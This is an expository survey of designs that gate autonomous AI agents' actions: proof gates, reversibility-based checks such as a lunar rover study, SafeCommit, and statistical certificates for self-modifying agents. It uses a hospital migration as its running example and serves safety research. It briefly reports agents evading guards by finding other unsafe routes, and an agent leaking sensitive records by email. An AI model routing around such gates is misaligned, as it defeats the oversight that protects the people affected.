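Most long tasks in this field avoid this obstacle because their proofs are not about the agent's later proofs. The proof for one batch of records is about a script and doesn't depend on what the agent will accept for the next batch. A certified plan for the whole migration also avoids the problem, since it consists of fixed instructions whose effects the agent can prove directly. The Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues avoids it too, because each proof covers the possible results of one tool call.

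Designers can let an agent improve its plan along the way without requiring it to trust itself. In the two-step migration, the agent can certify the plan to take step one and then undo it as if it were going to follow that plan to the end. The designers, rather than the agent, prove the general result about replacements that the gate may later accept. They do this once, from outside, using their belief that the theory is sound. Similarly, engineers prove the guarantee for Wabersich and Zeilinger's safety filter, rather than leaving the proof to the machine.

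This arrangement requires the gate to stay the same. The obstacle returns if the agent wants to replace its verifier or hand the job to another agent that will make its own decisions. Suppose Lean's developers release a new version of the kernel halfway through the migration. The agent might prove that the new kernel follows the same rules as the old one, but it can't use those rules to prove that everything they allow is true. The hospital's staff would have to approve the upgrade based on their own trust in Lean.

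## Demanding fewer proofs or weaker ones

So far the hospital has required a proof for every batch. Suppose that only four of its 20 batches contain prescriptions, and that the new system forwards each prescription to a pharmacy as soon as it arrives, so the hospital can't take it back. If a script damages one of the other 16 batches, staff can restore it from a copy, so the hospital could let the agent move those 16 without proofs. The agent then needs four proofs instead of 20, and at p = 0.95 its chance of finding them all rises from 36 percent to 0.95^4, or 81 percent.

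The hospital gives up its assurance about the other 16 batches. If 98 percent of scripts are correct, as assumed earlier, all 16 unproved scripts are correct 72 percent of the time. The agent finishes 81 percent of migrations, but only 59 percent with every record intact, unless somebody notices the damage and restores the batch. An agent with no gate would finish 67 percent with every record intact, but some of its errors would reach pharmacies.

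The saving also depends on how many steps an agent can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools for AI agents into five classes by how hard their effects are to undo. The lowest class contains 333 tools, mostly ones that only read data. Of the other 203, 115 are in the highest class because they have effects, such as disclosure, that no backup can reverse. These labels are drafts. In an AI-assisted review of 148 of them, one of the researchers agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo.

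### A rover that checks only what it can't undo

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, gate only the irreversible actions of a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed lunar base. In one mission, a module in a power unit has failed and the only spare is unusable. Neighbouring units contain good modules, but they are switched on, and removing a module from a unit that is on permanently damages the connector. To remove one, the rover needs approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

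An AI model proposes the actions, and a separate program decides whether the rover takes them. The program keeps a list of facts marked true, false or undecided. It starts from a few trusted facts, such as the locations of the units, and after that only measurements can change the list. The inventory record and the model's own claims never count as evidence. The program has two rules:

- The rover may take a reversible action unless the list marks one of its preconditions as false. If an action based on a guess fails, the rover has to check that guess before relying on it again.
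- The rover may take an irreversible action only if the list marks every precondition as true. If any are undecided, the program finds the cheapest set of measurements that would settle them in time, and the rover makes those first.

The rover can therefore reach for a part where the inventory lists it, and if the shelf is empty, it loses only some time. But it can't remove a module from a live unit until approval arrives from Earth. This gate checks measured facts instead of formal proofs, but like a proof gate, it doesn't depend on the planner being trustworthy.

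The soundness theorem guarantees that no irreversible action starts while one of its preconditions is false, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The list starts out correct and every update is correct, so anything it marks as true is true when the action starts. The theorem assumes that the trusted facts are true, that actions change only what they change in the model of the base, and that conclusive measurements are right. Some facts, such as whether a breaker has tripped, can change by themselves. The rover reads these just before each action, and the theorem assumes they don't change between the reading and the start of the action.

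Huang and colleagues compared this design with an optimistic rule, which allows any action whose preconditions aren't known to be false, and a cautious rule, which requires verified preconditions for every action. In 21,000 simplified trials with correct measurements, their design never took an irreversible action on a false precondition, while the optimistic rule did so in about 7 percent of trials. In 58 runs of the full simulation, the program withheld all 23 irreversible actions that the planner proposed with an undecided precondition, four of which the researchers had inserted. In 36 runs under the optimistic rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were harmful. Most of the checks were quick, typically one 5.7-second reading of a label.

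Measurements in the full simulation were wrong about 0.7 percent of the time. The design seems able to tolerate this, since harmful actions appeared in the simplified trials only when the error rate reached 5 percent, and then in 2 of 1,000 trials.

In the full simulation, checking fewer actions saved time but didn't raise the completion rate. The new design and the cautious rule each succeeded in 25 of 27 runs (three runs on each of nine missions). The median run under the new design took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times under the cautious rule.

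The cautious rule also created dead ends in the simplified trials. In 319 trials, the rover got stuck because it didn't know whether it was holding something, or what. It needed an empty gripper to read a label, but it couldn't put anything down without first verifying the preconditions. An exhaustive search of 30 of these states found no way forward in 29. Under the new design, the rover could just try putting the item down.

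The program can also stop with a certified hold, which means no policy relying only on verified facts could still carry out the blocked action. In one run, Earth was due to set 925 seconds into the mission and a reply took 308.5 seconds, so the rover had to send its question by 616.5 seconds. The planner proposed sending it at 723.5 seconds, so the program stopped the mission immediately. A proof-gated agent that has only failed to find a proof can't tell whether waiting would help.

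### When harmless steps combine

One objection is that individually harmless steps can add up to something permanent. Suppose the hospital has two backups of its old database. Deleting one is reversible, because the agent can copy the other, but deleting the second is then irreversible. A gate that always treats "delete a backup" as reversible would allow both. The formal definition used by Huang and colleagues has this gap, since it counts an action as irreversible only if the rover could never undo it in any state. The gap doesn't matter for their two irreversible actions, removing a live module and handing over cargo, because both are clear cases.

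One remedy is to classify each step according to the current state. Steps that the agent can each undo exactly from the state they leave behind can't combine into an irreversible result, because the agent can undo them in reverse order. The gate has to test each step against the state in which it will run. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that scores how reversible a tool call is and checks a proposed sequence against the current state without fully simulating the state afterwards. A check like that could miss the second deletion if the agent proposed both at once.

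Waghmare and Sufi say that undoing a step exactly requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent can restore that state itself, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In their experiments, restoring a saved file brought back the original text but erased edits that somebody else had made since. Similarly, if a nurse updates a patient's allergies after the migration, restoring the old batch could erase that update. Software can merge the two versions instead, but in the experiments this left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

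Leaks need a different remedy, because reading a record leaves nothing to undo. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes an agent that reads sensitive records and then emails them to a third party. A gate on irreversible steps would check the email, but it has to take the earlier reading into account. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard does this. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every recipient is on an approved list.

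They replayed the guard on recorded agent runs. It would have required approval in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have required it in 18. The guard caught the other 11 because it counts visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. On 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

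Agents can also postpone irreversible steps. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) recommends this for tasks in which users may change their instructions partway through. The hospital's agent could move the 16 other batches first, then find all four remaining proofs before sending any prescriptions. If it failed to find one of the proofs, no prescription would have left the hospital.

None of these remedies prevents accidents during steps that are normally reversible. The lunar rover dropped items 10 times in 196 attempts to pick up or place them. In five of its 58 runs, an item ended up where the rover could not retrieve it, and the mission failed. Huang and colleagues classed picking up and placing items as reversible because the rover can undo these actions when they work as intended.

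Agents may also look for a way around a gate. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of customer-service tasks in which guards blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

### Dividing up a small chance of error

The hospital could instead keep a gate on every batch but accept weaker evidence. Soteria already goes ahead with partly verified plans when its retries run out, but nobody knows how much risk that adds. A statistical certificate puts a limit on the risk.

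Suppose the hospital wants at most a 1 percent chance of accepting any bad step in a 100-step task. It can allow each step a 0.01 percent chance of error, since the total risk is at most the sum of the steps' risks, 100 × 0.01 = 1 percent, even if the steps aren't independent. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bound for a whole series of changes to an agent.

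Relaxing the proof requirement without limiting the total chance of error replaces a compounding risk of stalling with a compounding risk of acting wrongly. A proof-gated agent that finds the required proof at each step with probability p = 0.99 stalls in 63 percent of tasks with 100 independent steps. An agent that always acts, with a 1 percent chance of error at each step, finishes every task but makes at least one error in 63 percent of them.

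To keep the total risk fixed, the agent must collect more evidence at each step. Suppose it runs each script on a test copy, checks m records at random and accepts the script only if none is damaged. A script that damages a fraction f of the records passes with probability (1 − f)^m. To keep that probability below α for every script that damages at least one record in 1,000, the agent must check about 1,000 × ln(1/α) records.

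| Batches in the task | Error allowed per batch (1% in total) | Records to check per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4,603 |
| 20 | 0.05% | 7,598 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9,206 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 13,809 |

The evidence needed per batch grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, as does the number of retries a proof-gated agent must allow. But the certificate guarantees less than a proof does. The agent may accept a script that damages one record in 2,000, because that error rate is within the limit.

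Stricter tests also reject more good work. A script that damages one record in 10,000 is well within the limit, but it passes the test for a single batch only 63 percent of the time, and the stricter test for 100 batches only 40 percent of the time. The chance of stalling therefore also compounds, unless the scripts are nearly perfect.

### SafeCommit

Random sampling works for a batch of records, but an agent often has to act on information it can't sample, such as an old note about who may receive a file. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes a gate for this case. Suppose an agent has to delete a folder of temporary files and email a completion note, and its memory lists the folder as disposable and the address as approved. The gate has the agent consider several possible "worlds". In the first, both notes are right. In the second, the folder now holds shared results, and in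 the third, an attacker planted the address. Deleting is unsafe in the second world and emailing is unsafe in the third, so the agent does neither yet. It looks for an easy check that would rule out a world where an action is unsafe, such as finding out who owns the folder. If checking doesn't show that an action is safe, the agent waits, asks a human or gives up.

SafeCommit gives each possible world an implausibility score and discards those above a threshold. It sets the threshold using past cases in which the truth is known, so that the remaining set includes the true world at least, for example, 95 percent of the time. An action that is safe in every remaining world can be unsafe in reality only if the true world is missing from the set. The chance of an unsafe action is therefore at most α, which is 5 percent in this example, provided that new cases resemble the past ones and that the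 system correctly identifies which actions are safe in each world. If there is also a chance β that the system failed to generate the true world as a candidate, the limit rises to α + β.

In a simulation with α at 5 percent, SafeCommit acted unsafely in 2.6 percent of episodes and succeeded in the other 97.4 percent. An agent that trusted the most plausible world acted unsafely in 41.2 percent. Without the option to check, SafeCommit was about as safe but fell back in 52.8 percent of episodes. When the system left out the true world about 10 percent of the time, unsafe actions rose to 10.1 percent, and better calibration couldn't have fixed that. The simulation used clean, artificial choices among three to six worlds, so real agents may do considerably worse.

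Even a 2.6 percent risk per decision is too high for a long task. Over 100 independent decisions, the agent would have a 93 percent chance of acting unsafely at least once. Akewar and Ranjan acknowledge that their per-decision guarantee doesn't give a tight one for a whole mission, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions.

That takes far more calibration data. Their method needs at least 99 past cases for a 1 percent allowance and 9,999 for 0.01 percent. If the total allowance is 1 percent, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of decisions rather than to its logarithm. The 2,000 cases they used in each simulation run would be enough for only 20 decisions. The agent can reuse the same cases at every decision, but its earlier actions may make new situations less like those cases.

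### The statistical Gödel machine

An agent that keeps modifying itself doesn't know how many decisions it will make. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "statistical Gödel machine", which replaces the original Gödel machine's proof of improvement with a statistical test. The machine compares each proposed change with the current version on the same tasks, and adopts the change only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. A total error allowance, δ, limits the chance that the machine ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement.

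The original proposal gives round t an allowance of δ/(t × H), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … up to the planned number of rounds. If δ is 1 percent and 100 rounds are planned, the first change gets about 0.19 percent and the last about 0.002 percent. A variant screens changes with a quick test first and uses the allowance only on those that reach a full test. In one experiment, the researchers added an artificial gain of four percentage points to every full test. The variant accepted a change at its first full test, in round 1. The ordinary schedule accepted none, because it ran no full test until round 3, when the allowance was already smaller.

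In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues set the allowance for the kth full test at δ/(k(k + 1)). These allowances never add up to more than δ, so the agent can keep testing indefinitely. But if the evidence per test is limited, real improvements become harder to accept with each test. The table shows this for a change that wins 55 percent of comparisons with the current version, with at most 512 comparisons per test and a total allowance of 5 percent.

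| Full test | Error allowance | Chance of accepting the change | Upper limit for any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

So p falls as the agent continues, even if the proposed changes stay equally good. The revision also proves that under these conditions the agent will accept only finitely many changes, but gives no useful estimate of when the agent will stop accepting them. More evidence per test would help, but the remaining gains may shrink as the agent improves, and in the simplest of Wu and colleagues' tests, a gain half as large needs four times as many comparisons.

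In the simulations, strictly limiting the total error also prevented many useful changes. In one setting with small gains, the strict agent adopted a useless or harmful change in 0.15 percent of 40-round runs. An agent that allowed a 5 percent error at every test, with no limit on the total, did so in 3.95 percent. But the strict agent made only 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the other agent. Nearly all the errors it avoided were changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones.

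There is little evidence from real training. In 2025 the researchers reported a certified gain of 5.5 percentage points on an image-recognition benchmark, but the revision attributes that figure to a different baseline and gives 1.5 points for matched runs. In a new experiment, which had one run and two decisions, the gate accepted a change that raised an image classifier's accuracy by 11.9 points, then rejected one that made almost no difference. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, also counts every self-modification against a fixed error budget, but notes that such gates can only choose among things the underlying model can already do.

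*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a system with a looser goal. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent unacceptably worse, rather than the chance of ever accepting one. Each accepted change raises the error allowed in later tests, which counteracts the shrinking of that allowance. Across two models and three benchmarks, an average of 2.8 percent of the changes TRUST accepted were harmful, compared with 45.6 percent for a system that accepted any change that raised the score. TRUST also had better final performance than stricter statistical gates.

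With a limit of 5 percent, an agent that accepts 100 changes can expect up to about five bad ones. That may be acceptable for changes to a prompt, which the agent can later reverse. The same limit would be a poor rule for the hospital's four batches of prescriptions, where one bad script could send patients the wrong medicine.
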